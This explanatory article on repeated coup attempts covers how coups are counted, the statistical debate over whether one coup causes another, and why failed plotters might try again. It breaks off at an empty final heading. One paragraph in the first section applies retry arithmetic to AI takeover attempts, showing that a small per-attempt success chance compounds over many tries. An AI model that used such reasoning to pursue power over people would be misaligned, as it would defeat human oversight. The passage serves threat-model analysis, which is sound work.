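# Repeated coup attempts and what they show about retries in seizing power

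## What is a coup attempt, and what is the coup trap?

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders of a state to remove its ruler. Researchers have recorded roughly 500 since 1950, and about half succeeded. The number varies widely by country, from none in Botswana and South Africa to at least 17 in Sudan since independence. This clustering makes coups useful for studying what follows a failed bid for power.

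Two of Sudan's attempts came less than five weeks apart in 2021. Omar al-Bashir, who had taken power in a coup in 1989, lost it in another in April 2019, amid mass protests. The generals who replaced him, led by Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, agreed to share power with civilians. An officer would lead the joint Sovereignty Council for 21 months, and a civilian would take over in May 2021 (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023, *African coups in the COVID-19 era*). Burhan stayed on after May. On 21 September, rebel troops tried to seize the military headquarters and the state broadcaster in Omdurman, across the Nile from the capital. The army retook the buildings they had occupied and arrested more than 30 soldiers, and the government blamed officers and civilians loyal to Bashir. On 25 October, Burhan himself carried out a successful coup, dissolving the government and arresting the prime minister, Abdalla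 Hamdok.

Specialists did not precisely predict Burhan's coup in Sudan. In a 2021 article for the Cairo Review of Global Affairs, which their university posted six days before the coup, Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou wrote that Sudan had so far avoided a run of coups like Mali's. They did warn of tension between the officers and the civilians in the government.

A *recurrence* is another coup attempt in the same country, whoever makes it, while a *retry* is another attempt by the same person or group that failed before. Sudan's second attempt, which came within weeks of the first, was a recurrence but not a retry. If the government's account is right, the September plotters wanted the old dictator's camp back in power, and Burhan, who led the second attempt, commanded the army that stopped them.

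Niger has had repeated coup attempts without a confirmed retry by the same plotters. In March 2021 an air force unit attacked the presidential palace two days before the inauguration of Mohamed Bazoum, and the government praised the presidential guard for its loyalty. In July 2023 the guard's commander, Abdourahamane Tchiani, overthrew Bazoum. On 29 August 2026 soldiers, some of them from the front line of the war against jihadist groups, tried to overthrow Tchiani. They fought his forces in the capital for several hours and lost, according to Ben Hammou's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026). The closest case to a retry is that of Ousmane Cissé, a former interior minister. The government arrested him in April 2022 and alleged that he had taken part in the 2021 attempt and had plotted another for March 2022, which never took place.

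A person can also stage two coups without retrying a failed one. Assimi Goïta of Mali led a coup in August 2020 and removed the transitional president nine months later. The first coup succeeded, so the second shows little about what people do after they fail.

### What counts as an attempt

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the definition that later datasets build on. It counts an event as a coup attempt if soldiers or other members of the state elite try, illegally and openly, to unseat the sitting executive. The target must be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over food rations is only a mutiny. The plotters must come from inside the state, which rules out rebel armies, protesting crowds and foreign invaders, such as the Tanzanian army that removed Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. The 1953 overthrow in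 Iran counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, though probably with the CIA's influence.

Civilians in government can also attempt coups. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, made an attempt in 1962 that failed because the army would not back him. Counting only attempts by soldiers would miss cases like his and bias the data towards successes. An attempt must also be illegal, which excludes pressure such as a Thai general bluntly advising his prime minister to step down in 2008. An attempt counts even without bloodshed, and most have had none.

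The definition also excludes self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes powers that the constitution denies him. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these from their list of candidate coups. Sudan's October coup is close to a self-coup, since Burhan was already head of state. Powell and Thyne still record it as a successful coup, and VOA's *Coups in Africa* (2023) lists Hamdok as the deposed leader.

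Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters take power and hold it for at least seven days. Anything less is a failed coup, like the one that removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991. They admit that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered asking instead whether the plotters had installed a government of their own choosing, but that requires knowing what the plotters wanted, and coup leaders almost always say they want democracy. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, wait ten days before calling a coup successful, because the first days are often uncertain at home and abroad.

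The requirement that an attempt be overt, meaning that somebody makes a visible move, matters most for the study of retries. If the police arrest the plotters the night before, the event is a plot and is not counted as an attempt. Sudan's authorities announced the arrest of 16 officers for plotting in July 2019, and they reportedly thwarted another plot in October 2020. Chin and Kirkpatrick treat both as plots. They class the September 2021 event as an attempt because observers generally accept that the plotters moved.

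### How many there have been

Under these rules, Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. That is an average of seven or eight attempts a year worldwide, and nearly five over the whole period for each country that had any. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s. By 3 October 2023 the total had reached 492, with 245 successes and 247 failures, according to figures VOA published. The 35 extra attempts average fewer than three a year, although revisions to older entries may make the comparison less exact.

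The world total has changed little since then. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) put it at "more than 490" in July 2026. Powell and Thyne have since added the August 2026 attempt in Niger to their data page, and they warn that substantial revisions will follow.

Colpus, a dataset that the political scientist John Chin maintains, starts in 1946 and has a higher count, with regional totals that add up to 593 attempts through 2022. Nearly all the recent attempts happened in Africa. In The African Mirror's *Benin's failed coup*, Chin counted 17 there between 2020 and early December 2025, 11 of them successful. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* lists the same 11 successes but one fewer failure. Three of these attempts fell within eight weeks at the end of 2025, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025). Soldiers took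 power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, but an attempt in Benin failed after Nigeria and the West African regional bloc sent forces to help the government.

The largest collection is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. It includes 281 conspiracies, which the other counts mostly leave out. The table excludes those conspiracies and compares the remaining events with Powell and Thyne's figures and three counts for 1950–2017. Albrecht and colleagues made one of these three counts and used the other two, by De Bruin and by Marshall and Marshall, for comparison.

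| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, first release | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Powell and Thyne, as given by VOA | 1950–October 2023 | 492 | 245 | 50% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

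Two datasets can have similar totals but count different events. Albrecht and colleagues came within two of Powell and Thyne's total for the same years, yet dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups and added 37 others. The Cline Center's version history at the Illinois Data Bank shows that it reclassified Brazil in December 2022 from an attempt to a conspiracy. One such decision barely changes a world total, but in a country with only two recorded attempts, it can create or erase a recurrence.

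Retries are even harder to identify. Powell and Thyne's basic list records each coup's country and whether it succeeded or failed, so a reader can count how often coups recur in a country but cannot tell whether the same people tried again. Newer datasets include information about the plotters. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) sorts the leaders of 474 coups into civilians and junior, mid-ranking and senior officers, which allows comparisons between kinds of leader. Finding retries would require tracking individuals from a failed coup to whatever they did next.

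### What the counts leave out

Plots are the biggest gap in Powell and Thyne's data, and they were left out on purpose. Large news outlets often miss plots, and governments have reasons to invent them, since a plot can justify emergency rule or the arrest of a rival. When Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged plot, no outsider could tell whether they would have acted. The Cline Center's figures give a rough idea of how much the exclusion matters, with realized coups making up 54 percent of its events without conspiracies and 41 percent with them. Even that understates the gap, because officers who discussed a coup and decided against it usually leave no record.

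Requiring a visible move excludes most invented plots, but not staged attempts. In June 2024, troops loyal to the Bolivian general Juan José Zúñiga tried to storm the presidential palace and gave up within hours. Zúñiga then told reporters that President Luis Arce had ordered the attempt to make himself look like a defender of democracy. Chin and Wright (2024), in *Can Bolivia Ever Escape the Coup Trap?*, report that analysts thought this possible. They also note that Arce had sacked Zúñiga the day before, which gave the general a motive of his own. Coders have to classify such an event even though they may never learn who was telling the truth.

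Small failures may also have escaped notice. Powell and Thyne could find no evidence for 171 of the coups on earlier scholars' lists. They found no statistically significant clustering of these cases by region or year. This is some evidence that the data do not favour one region over another, but it is weaker evidence about attempts that collapsed quickly and that no source recorded.

About half of coup attempts succeed, but that rate covers only attempts that somebody chose to launch, and people who expect to lose tend to wait or give up. An officer picked at random who tried to overthrow his president would have a less than even chance. Africa's recent record fits this reading. VOA counted 8 successes in 22 attempts there in the 2000s, and 9 in 14 between 2020 and October 2023. Powell's explanation is that foreign governments have tolerated coups less since the Cold War, especially since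 2000, so plotters wait until conditions at home are terrible or until they think they can survive the reaction. The numbers are small, but they suggest that plotters became choosier, not that coups became easier.

The average also combines attempts by very different attackers. Albrecht and colleagues found that coups by officers who already belong to the political elite are much more likely to succeed than coups by officers outside it. Outsiders led 286 of the 477 attempts in their data. Burhan, who acted from the top of the state, had advantages that a frontline soldier in Niger did not.

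### The coup trap and the question of retries

The *coup trap* is the pattern in which a country that has had a coup faces a higher risk of further coups. The term applies regardless of who makes the next attempt or whether the earlier coup caused it.

Powell's example is Mali, which had four attempts in about a decade after twenty years with none. He told VOA that a recent coup can signal a breakdown of normal politics and prompt counter-coups by rivals within the army. Runs of coups do end, sometimes for decades. Bolivia had 28 attempts between 1946 and 1982, by Chin and Wright's count, and then none from 1984 until November 2019. Benin had nine in its first fifteen years of independence, then none for half a century after January 1975. Statistical tests are needed to determine whether one attempt makes the next more likely or some countries are simply prone to coups, because histories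 like these cannot settle the question.

People who study the risks of advanced AI ask about retries because repetition can make an unlikely success probable. In an *AI takeover attempt*, an AI system tries to gain lasting power over people without their consent. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. At 1 percent per attempt, it takes 69. A defence that works 95 times in 100 is therefore good protection against a single attempt but poor protection against an attacker who loses nothing by failing. This calculation assumes that failure leaves the attacker free to try again and doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. Neither assumption is safe for coup plotters, who can lose their freedom or their lives when they fail, and whose target can learn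 from the attempt.

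## Does one coup attempt make another more likely?

Coup attempts bunch together. Togo had five in 1991, and Burkina Faso had three plots, a failed attempt and a successful coup in 1983 alone. Most statistical studies find a "coup trap", in which a country that has had one coup is more likely to have another, but researchers agree much less about why. One coup may cause the next, or a weak state and a divided army may cause both. Most of the evidence also comes from successful coups, so it may not apply to retries, which follow failed ones.

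### The original finding

*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) is the standard reference on the coup trap. It uses political and economic data from 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 to examine what makes a government likely to fall to a coup.

Londregan and Poole's main difficulty was that poverty and coups may each cause the other. If so, a country could suffer repeated coups only because the first had made it poorer, and comparing incomes and coups would not show which came first. They therefore estimated the two relationships together, so that income could affect the chance of a coup and coups could affect income growth. Low income strongly raised the risk of a coup. After they allowed for this, a past coup still made further coups more likely. They found little evidence that coups slowed growth.

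If coups barely slow growth, as that last result suggests, the poverty they leave behind can't be the main cause of the trap. But later economists found more damage. A review by Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (2016), cites a study by Erik Meyersson that traced the harm to successful coups against democratic governments. In those countries, at least, a coup may make another more likely by weakening the economy.

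Londregan and Poole studied only coups that overthrew governments, so the original coup trap finding does not cover failed attempts like Mamadou Dia's in Senegal in 1962. A study like theirs would leave out most of Bolivia's 28 coup attempts between 1946 and 1982. Coups removed eleven of the 24 leaders who ruled the country in those years, according to Chin and Wright, so about seventeen attempts removed nobody.

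### How large the rise is and how fast it fades

In *Grand Extortion*, the Oxford economists Collier and Hoeffler (2006) used worldwide data on successful coups up to 2003 to estimate how much one coup raises the risk of another. In their model, a country with average characteristics had a 1.57 percent risk of a coup in any given year. One year after a coup, the risk was about 164 percent higher, or roughly 4.1 percent. After ten years it had fallen by 73 percent, apparently to about 1.1 percent. A coup in the previous year was a stronger warning sign than low income or partial democracy. Halving a country's income per head raised the risk by 34 percent, and partly democratic regimes had about twice the risk of full democracies or full autocracies.

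The same economists had earlier studied Africa alone in *Coup Traps* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2005), using political scientist Patrick McGowan's list of 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups. They counted every event as a plot, since a coup has to start as one. The average country had a 10.4 percent risk of a new plot each year, and doubling the time since the last plot cut that risk by 62.7 percent. The average gap between plots was nearly nine years, so this is roughly the difference in risk between a country that has gone nine years without a plot and one that has gone seventeen or eighteen.

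Rulers may have invented some of these plots, and a ruler who invents several can create a false cluster. Collier and Hoeffler looked for signs of this and found that much the same factors predicted plots and actual attempts. The one clear difference was that poverty made a plot more likely to become an attempt. When they counted only attempts, or only successful coups, recent events still predicted new ones.

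Estimates like these depend on which other factors a researcher includes, and scholars have proposed about a hundred causes of coups without agreeing on a list. Gassebner and colleagues addressed this problem with a method called extreme bounds analysis. They ran more than three million regressions, which are statistical models that estimate the link between coups and one factor while holding others constant. Each used a different mix of 66 factors that earlier researchers had tested. They counted a factor as reliably linked to coups if the link pointed the same way in nearly all of the regressions. The data cover 164 countries month by month from 1952 to 2011 and count successful and failed attempts alike.

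Most of the 66 factors failed the test, including the size and funding of the army and whether a country was a democracy. A past coup passed easily when Gassebner and colleagues compared countries with others in the same region. It was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link, in 99 percent of about 34,000 regressions. On average, a country with a past coup had a monthly coup risk 1.3 percentage points higher, before accounting for the time since the last one. That is a big difference, because the average monthly risk was below 1 percent.

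The London School of Economics' *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes a newer estimate, from a project by master's students on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. A coup in the past five years was associated with about 10 percentage points more predicted risk. These points probably do not represent a literal yearly probability of a coup. The students call Haiti's 2024 score of about 0.3 relatively low, but a 30 percent chance of a coup within a year would be very high for almost any country.

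Latin America shows the same pattern, but only under some political systems. In *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014) studied 18 Latin American countries over the twentieth century and found that recent coups raised an incumbent's risk of losing power to another one. Where opponents could not compete openly for office, the risk to presidents started high and declined with time, but it was substantially lower on average and stayed level where they could. If open competition can end the cycle of coups, the causes of that cycle can't all be permanent features of a country. Lehoucq returned to the ways out of the coup trap in a 2026 book.

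### The dispute over income

Researchers still argue about the role that Londregan and Poole gave to poverty. Collier and Hoeffler found support for it in worldwide data, where doubling income per head cut the yearly risk of a coup by about 26 percent. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) ran a close copy of Londregan and Poole's model on data from 1960 to 2000. Their estimates imply that doubling income cuts the odds of a coup by about a quarter.

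Other studies found little or no link between income and coups. In Latin America, Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán saw no link between coups and income, growth or inequality. The level of income was significant in only 22 percent of the regressions that Gassebner and colleagues ran with regional comparisons, while slow growth was significant in 79 percent. Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, also found that the level of income has a weak effect, but they estimated that a recession raises the probability of an attempt in the following year by 47 percent. The students at the London School of Economics rated even growth as a fairly weak predictor on its own.

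Studies may disagree about income partly because some count coup attempts and others count only successes. In the African data, Collier and Hoeffler found that poverty made an attempt more likely to succeed. Income should then have a larger effect in studies that count overthrows than in those that count attempts. Several results fit this pattern. Londregan and Poole counted overthrows and found a strong effect, while Gassebner and colleagues counted attempts and found a weak one. But Belkin and Schofer counted attempts and still found an effect. Latin America may be a special case because income varies less among its countries than across the world, which makes any effect harder to detect.

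Income matters to the coup trap because poverty could produce a run of coups even if none of them caused another. Income changes slowly, so a country that was poor at its first coup is usually still poor at its second.

### The missing evidence on failed attempts

To learn whether a failed coup attempt makes another more likely, a researcher would compare countries after a failed attempt with similar countries that had no attempt, and do the same for successful coups. None of these researchers reports that comparison. The table lists what each counted as the earlier event and what each tried to predict.

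| Study | Coverage | Earlier event | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Londregan and Poole | 121 countries, 1950–1982 | Successful coups | Successful coups |
| Belkin and Schofer | 167 countries, 1960–2000 | Successful coups in the past ten years | All attempts |
| Collier and Hoeffler, Africa | 1960–2001 | Plots, whatever became of them | Plots, attempts and successful coups, each in turn |
| Collier and Hoeffler, world | Up to 2003 | Successful coups | Successful coups |
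| Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán | 18 countries, twentieth century | Recent military coups | Overthrow of the incumbent |
| Gassebner and colleagues | 164 countries, 1952–2011 | All attempts | All attempts |

Gassebner and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of failed attempts, since about half of the 465 attempts in their data failed. But pooling failed and successful attempts can hide a difference between them. Suppose that a successful coup added two percentage points to a country's risk of another attempt and a failed one added nothing. A researcher who pooled equal numbers of each would report a rise of about one point, and readers would wrongly apply it to failures. The pooled figure could be positive even if failed attempts lowered the risk, for instance because the ruler purged disloyal officers afterwards. This is the weakest part of the argument that a failed attempt makes another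 more likely.

The usual explanations of the trap also fit successful coups better than failed ones. Collier and Hoeffler argue that rulers who took power by force have trouble calling force illegitimate, because whatever justified their own coup would justify the next. A ruler who has just defeated a coup doesn't have this problem. Belkin and Schofer note that coups undermine the courts and legislatures that could check a later one. They also cite the political scientist Samuel Finer's observation that the winners of a coup soon face a threat from other military units. A failed attempt may also weaken courts and legislatures, but it leaves no new junta for rival officers to challenge.

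Plotters have to find allies in secret, and each ally must believe that enough others will join. Gassebner and colleagues suggest that a recent coup helps later plotters by showing that this can be done. The explanation also applies to failed attempts, but their lesson is mixed, because officers learn both that somebody managed to organise a coup and that this was not enough.

Among the 144 African coup attempts that Collier and Hoeffler analysed, those that followed a longer gap since the previous event were more likely to succeed. They do not discuss this result, and they report the estimate as zero to three decimal places, so the size of the effect is unclear. Rulers may be more alert just after an attempt. Alternatively, officers who strike during a turbulent period may be less well prepared, in which case waiting would not have helped them.

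### Why a raised risk does not prove causation

Statisticians distinguish two reasons why an event may recur in the same place. *State dependence* means the event itself changes the chance that it happens again. *Heterogeneity* means countries differ in lasting ways that make some prone to coups, whether or not they have just had one. Either can produce a coup trap in the data.

Imagine 100 countries in which attempts have no effect at all on later attempts. Twenty of the countries are prone to coups and have a 20 percent risk every year. The other 80 are calm and have a 1 percent risk. In a typical year the prone countries produce 4 attempts and the calm ones 0.8, which makes 4.8 in all. An observer who looks only at the countries that had an attempt is therefore looking mostly at prone ones, and their average risk in the next year is

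(4 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%) ÷ 4.8 = 16.8%.

The other 95.2 countries had a quiet year. On average 16 of them are prone and 79.2 are calm, so their risk in the next year is

(16 × 20% + 79.2 × 1%) ÷ 95.2 = 4.2%.

The risk of a coup attempt can be four times as high after an earlier attempt even if attempts don't cause one another, because an attempt is evidence that the country was already prone to them. The rise that Collier and Hoeffler measured one year after a coup was smaller, at a little over two and a half times the average, so its size doesn't prove that coups cause more coups.

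The fact that the effect fades doesn't show that one coup attempt makes another more likely either. Collier and Hoeffler argue that because the effect weakens with time, it can't come only from fixed differences between countries. But it also fades in the example, where fixed differences are the only cause. Each year without another attempt makes it more likely that the country's risk was always low and the attempt was a rare event.

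| Quiet years since the attempt | Chance that the country is prone | Risk in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 63% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 37% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 7% | 2.3% |

In this example, the risk drops by about half in ten years, less than the 73 percent drop that Collier and Hoeffler found. If the prone countries had a yearly risk of 30 percent instead of 20, it would drop by about 76 percent. Collier and Hoeffler hold income, growth and the type of regime constant, so only unmeasured differences could mislead them in this way. But worldwide data leave out many things that matter to a plotter, such as who commands the capital's garrison.

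### Separating the two explanations

In its simplest form, the problem is to estimate *b* in an equation like this:

risk in a given year = *a* + *b* × (recent attempt) + measured conditions.

Here *a* is a country's lasting proneness to coup attempts, which varies between countries, and *b* is the effect of a recent attempt. In the 100-country example, *b* is zero, but a researcher who ignored the differences in *a* would estimate *b* at 12.6 percentage points, the gap between 16.8 and 4.2 percent.

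The obvious remedy is to measure what makes countries prone to coups. Belkin and Schofer built an index of structural risk from the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the political system, and whether a coup had succeeded in the past ten years. When they sorted every country-year by its score, the lowest-risk quarter contained 7 coups and attempts in 1,366 country-years, and the highest-risk quarter contained 198 in 1,369. The index also flagged 47 percent of first coups, although about 96 percent of its warnings of a first coup were false alarms. No earlier coup could have caused a first coup, so this is evidence that some countries are prone to coups before they have one.

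Belkin and Schofer next tested how much a count of recent coups helps predict another. In their version of Londregan and Poole's model, each extra coup in the past ten years multiplied the odds of another by about 1.8. When they added unrest, wars and military rule to the model, the figure fell to about 1.3. Adding their index as well lowered it to 1.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

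The drop is hard to interpret as evidence that most of the trap is heterogeneity, because the index already includes successful coups from the past ten years and so overlaps with the count. Controlling for military rule is also a problem, because military rule multiplied the odds of a coup by more than six and is often the result of an earlier coup. If a coup brings in a junta and juntas make coups more likely, then the first coup helped cause the second, and holding military rule constant hides that effect. The same problem arises with the army's influence over government, which the students at the London School of Economics ranked as by far the strongest predictor.

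Past coups can also be a poor guide to how prone a country is to another. Belkin and Schofer compare Syria, whose last successful coup had been in 1970, with France, whose last had been in 1958. France had no further successful coups because its institutions gave officers little opportunity to seize power. Syria's rulers restrained their officers through patronage, rival security forces and an army stacked with loyal ethnic groups, and if they had stopped, conspiracies would probably have returned. A model that estimates risk from recent coups would rate the two countries about the same.

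#### Comparing a country with itself

A stricter method, called country fixed effects, compares each country only with itself at other times. This removes every constant difference between countries, recorded or not, so researchers do not have to measure how prone each country is to coups.

When Gassebner and colleagues did this, simply having had a coup was no longer a robust predictor. The estimates were positive or negative depending on which other factors were included, and their average was slightly below zero. Gassebner and colleagues attribute this to the variable changing little over time, since a country that has had one coup counts as having a past coup from then on.

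The time since the last coup held up better. Gassebner and colleagues described it with three terms, so that risk could fall quickly at first and more slowly later. None of the three was robust on its own, but together they remained significant. In the median regression, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about three times in a million, although the evidence was much weaker in a minority of regressions. So even within a single country, how recently the last coup happened helps predict the next. This is the best evidence in these studies that heterogeneity doesn't fully explain repeated coups.

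The method is also biased against finding a trap. Suppose a country with a constant risk happened to have exactly two attempts in twenty years. For an attempt chosen at random from those with a year after them, the other attempt is equally likely to fall in any of the remaining nineteen years, so the chance that it falls in the next year is 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. After a quiet year, both attempts are among the other nineteen years, so the chance is 2 in 19, or about 11 percent. The attempts had no influence on each other, but the comparison makes each one appear to halve the risk. The economist Stephen Nickell analysed the general form of this problem in 1981, and Londregan and Poole cite him. The bias shrinks as the record gets longer. Since it lowers estimates of the trap, it can't explain the effect of recent coups that Gassebner and colleagues still found.

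#### Conditions that change

Fixed effects control only for a country's permanent features, which cannot explain why Bolivia had frequent coup attempts in one period and none in another. Between 1946 and 1982 it averaged about three attempts every four years. If that rate had continued, the chance of no attempts in the 35 years after 1984 would have been less than one in a billion.

That does not show that the early attempts caused one another. The run ended when Bolivia became a democracy, which could have lowered the risk by itself. Unrest continued under democracy. Chin and Wright recount that popular protests forced two presidents to resign between 2003 and 2005, without a coup. Soldiers intervened again in November 2019, amid mass protests over a disputed election. The attempt of June 2024 came during one of Bolivia's worst recessions in decades and a split in the ruling party. It also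 came less than five years after the previous one, as the coup trap would predict, but the recession and the split might have been enough to produce it.

A short crisis can create a cluster too. Fiji had coups in May and October 1987, after an election that April had replaced a government led by indigenous politicians. The election gave a motive for both coups, but someone who knew only the dates might conclude that the first triggered the second. Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that they can't rule out that a temporary condition missing from their data caused both the coup and the risk that followed. In the within-country regressions by Gassebner and colleagues, government crises and civil war were among the most robust predictors of an attempt, and either can last for years. An attempt can also start or deepen such a crisis, in which case the crisis is part of how one attempt leads to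 another.

The ethnic make-up of an army can lead to coup attempts for decades. In *The Ethnic Army and the State* (2016), the political scientist Kristen Harkness examines African rulers who filled their armies with members of their own ethnic group to keep the army loyal. Officers from other groups may rebel while a ruler is pushing them out. Once one group dominates the officer corps, its members have reason to rebel if a leader from another group takes office and threatens their position. An army like this can outlast several rulers, so a country may have repeated coups for the same underlying reason.

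Worldwide studies cannot easily test her argument. Gassebner and colleagues found that the ethnic diversity of the population was not a robust predictor, but they had no measure of the ethnic make-up of the army. Comparing a country with itself would control for the army's make-up only if it stayed the same throughout the period. It often changes, and a coup can be the cause. When an officer seizes power and promotes his own group, he may create the grievance behind the next coup. Researchers therefore need the history of each army to tell whether its ethnic make-up began under a colonial or civilian government, which is a case of heterogeneity, or was the work of a coup leader, which is a way for one coup to cause another.

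A cleaner test would need coup attempts that happened for reasons unrelated to a country's underlying risk, much as a medical trial assigns a drug at random. Researchers can't arrange that, and Gassebner and colleagues present their results only as correlations. The within-country evidence makes it likely that a coup adds to the risk for a few years, but nobody has shown how much of the rise it causes. The rise is well documented after successful coups, but these studies do not establish on their own that risk goes up after failed attempts.

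## Why would anyone try again after a failed coup?

Plotters who fail have usually lost allies and the advantage of surprise, and the ruler may know who they are. A second attempt is therefore likely to have worse odds than the first. It can still be a sensible gamble for someone who expects to be purged anyway, or to be pardoned if he fails again. Economists and political scientists have built models of this choice that help explain why some people stop after one failure and others don't.

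### When the gamble pays

Suppose that success is worth *V* to a plotter and failure would cost him *C*. He can also wait, and *W* is what he expects to get if he does. If his chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That beats waiting when

*p* > (*W* + *C*) ÷ (*V* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success at which he should act. Here it is for three plotters, with made-up values.

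| Plotter's situation | *V* | *C* | *W* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if he waits, harsh punishment if he fails | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Expects a purge if he waits | 100 | 100 | −40 | 30% |
| Expects a pardon if he fails | 100 | 20 | 0 | About 17% |

The second plotter accepts worse odds than the first because doing nothing is dangerous too. Idi Amin was in roughly this position in Uganda in 1971, when he overthrew President Milton Obote, who was trying to remove him from his command. The third plotter can accept poor odds because he would lose little if he failed.

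Waiting can also have a positive value. If an officer has the same stakes as the first plotter and expects a 70 percent chance of success next year, he should value waiting at 40. He should not act on a 60 percent chance today, even though that is above the 50 percent in the table.

A plotter may try again after a failed coup because waiting has become more dangerous, even if his chance of success has fallen. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when those rivals are temporarily less able to stage a coup. The weeks after a failed attempt are probably such a time, so a plotter who has escaped arrest has reason to fear waiting. Suppose he values success at 100 and failure at −100, and the failed coup lowers the value of waiting from 0 to −40. The chance of success he needs to justify an attempt then falls from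 50 to 30 percent. Even if his actual chance falls from 55 to 35 percent, trying again is still his better option.

Fear of a purge can also push officers who had no part in the first attempt towards a coup of their own. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, concludes from a theoretical model that "indiscriminate terror topples regimes, selective terror protects them". One possible reason is that wide and unpredictable punishment makes waiting less worthwhile for all officers, including loyal ones who would be unaffected if the ruler punished only the plotters.

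Nobody can observe these values directly, but success rates provide indirect evidence of them. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fitted a model with a similar threshold to the Cline Center's data for 1950–2021. They set the value of waiting to zero, which reduces the formula to 1 ÷ (1 + *V*/*C*). They note that coup attempts have become rarer over time, yet the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Capozza explains this by arguing that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk. The success rate then depends on what plotters stand to gain and lose, and is little guide to how strong their targets are.

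If Capozza is right, retries could succeed about as often as first attempts even if failure ruins most plotters' chances, because the plotters whose chances were ruined would not try again. A success rate of one half also would not show what drives plotters. The first plotter in the table needs even odds, but so does a frightened one who would gain only 20 from success, lose 100 from failure and lose 40 by waiting.

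### Why officers back the likely winner

The formula takes the chance of success as given, but that chance depends on what other officers do in the first hours of a coup, and most of them had no part in planning it. *Seizing power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

According to a review by the historian Danny Orbach, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They backed the side they thought would win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers. Singh therefore rejects the common idea that a coup resembles an election, in which officers support the cause they prefer. He also rejects the common idea that a coup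 is a battle won by the stronger side. Both sides want to rule the country without ruining it, so they avoid using all their force, and the losers usually surrender or flee.

A coup attempt is what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. The belief that a coup will succeed can therefore make it succeed. Plotters try to persuade officers that most of the army has already joined them, a bluff that Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They seize broadcasting stations for this reason. Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones because they have more influence over what others believe.

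A coup's opponents can also bluff. In Singh's account of the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters had no support and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, called off their assault on the parliament, and soon lost.

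Fear of civil war adds to the pressure to side with the likely winner. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says military officers fear a repeat of the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed. Some told him they had backed the side that was starting to win, even though they preferred the other, to avoid bloodshed.

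Singh uses the same reasoning to explain the coup trap. If the last coup succeeded, officers expect others to support the next one, so they support it too. The effect should reverse after a failure. An officer who watched a group of plotters lose has good reason to expect them to lose again, and to think his colleagues expect the same. A retry therefore has a disadvantage that a first attempt doesn't, though it may be smaller in a country where other groups' coups have succeeded.

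Baker and colleagues offer some evidence that support matters, since 71 of the 82 coups with broad popular support in their data succeeded. Part of that may be because people join a coup once it is already winning, as Singh would expect. They also report that none of 198 "conspiratorial" coups, which they treat as attacks with few participants, succeeded. That result probably comes from the coding, because the Cline Center's conspiracies are plots that nobody launched.

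Orbach thinks Singh's theory is broadly right but goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, and at first some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt, and they lost their support. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, as Singh would have advised. But they failed to capture or kill President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded their tanks.

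The Japanese officers lost because of the emperor's authority, which would have been just as great at a second attempt. Plotters like those in Turkey could at least plan to silence the president next time, although they would face the same hostile crowds.

### What a failure teaches

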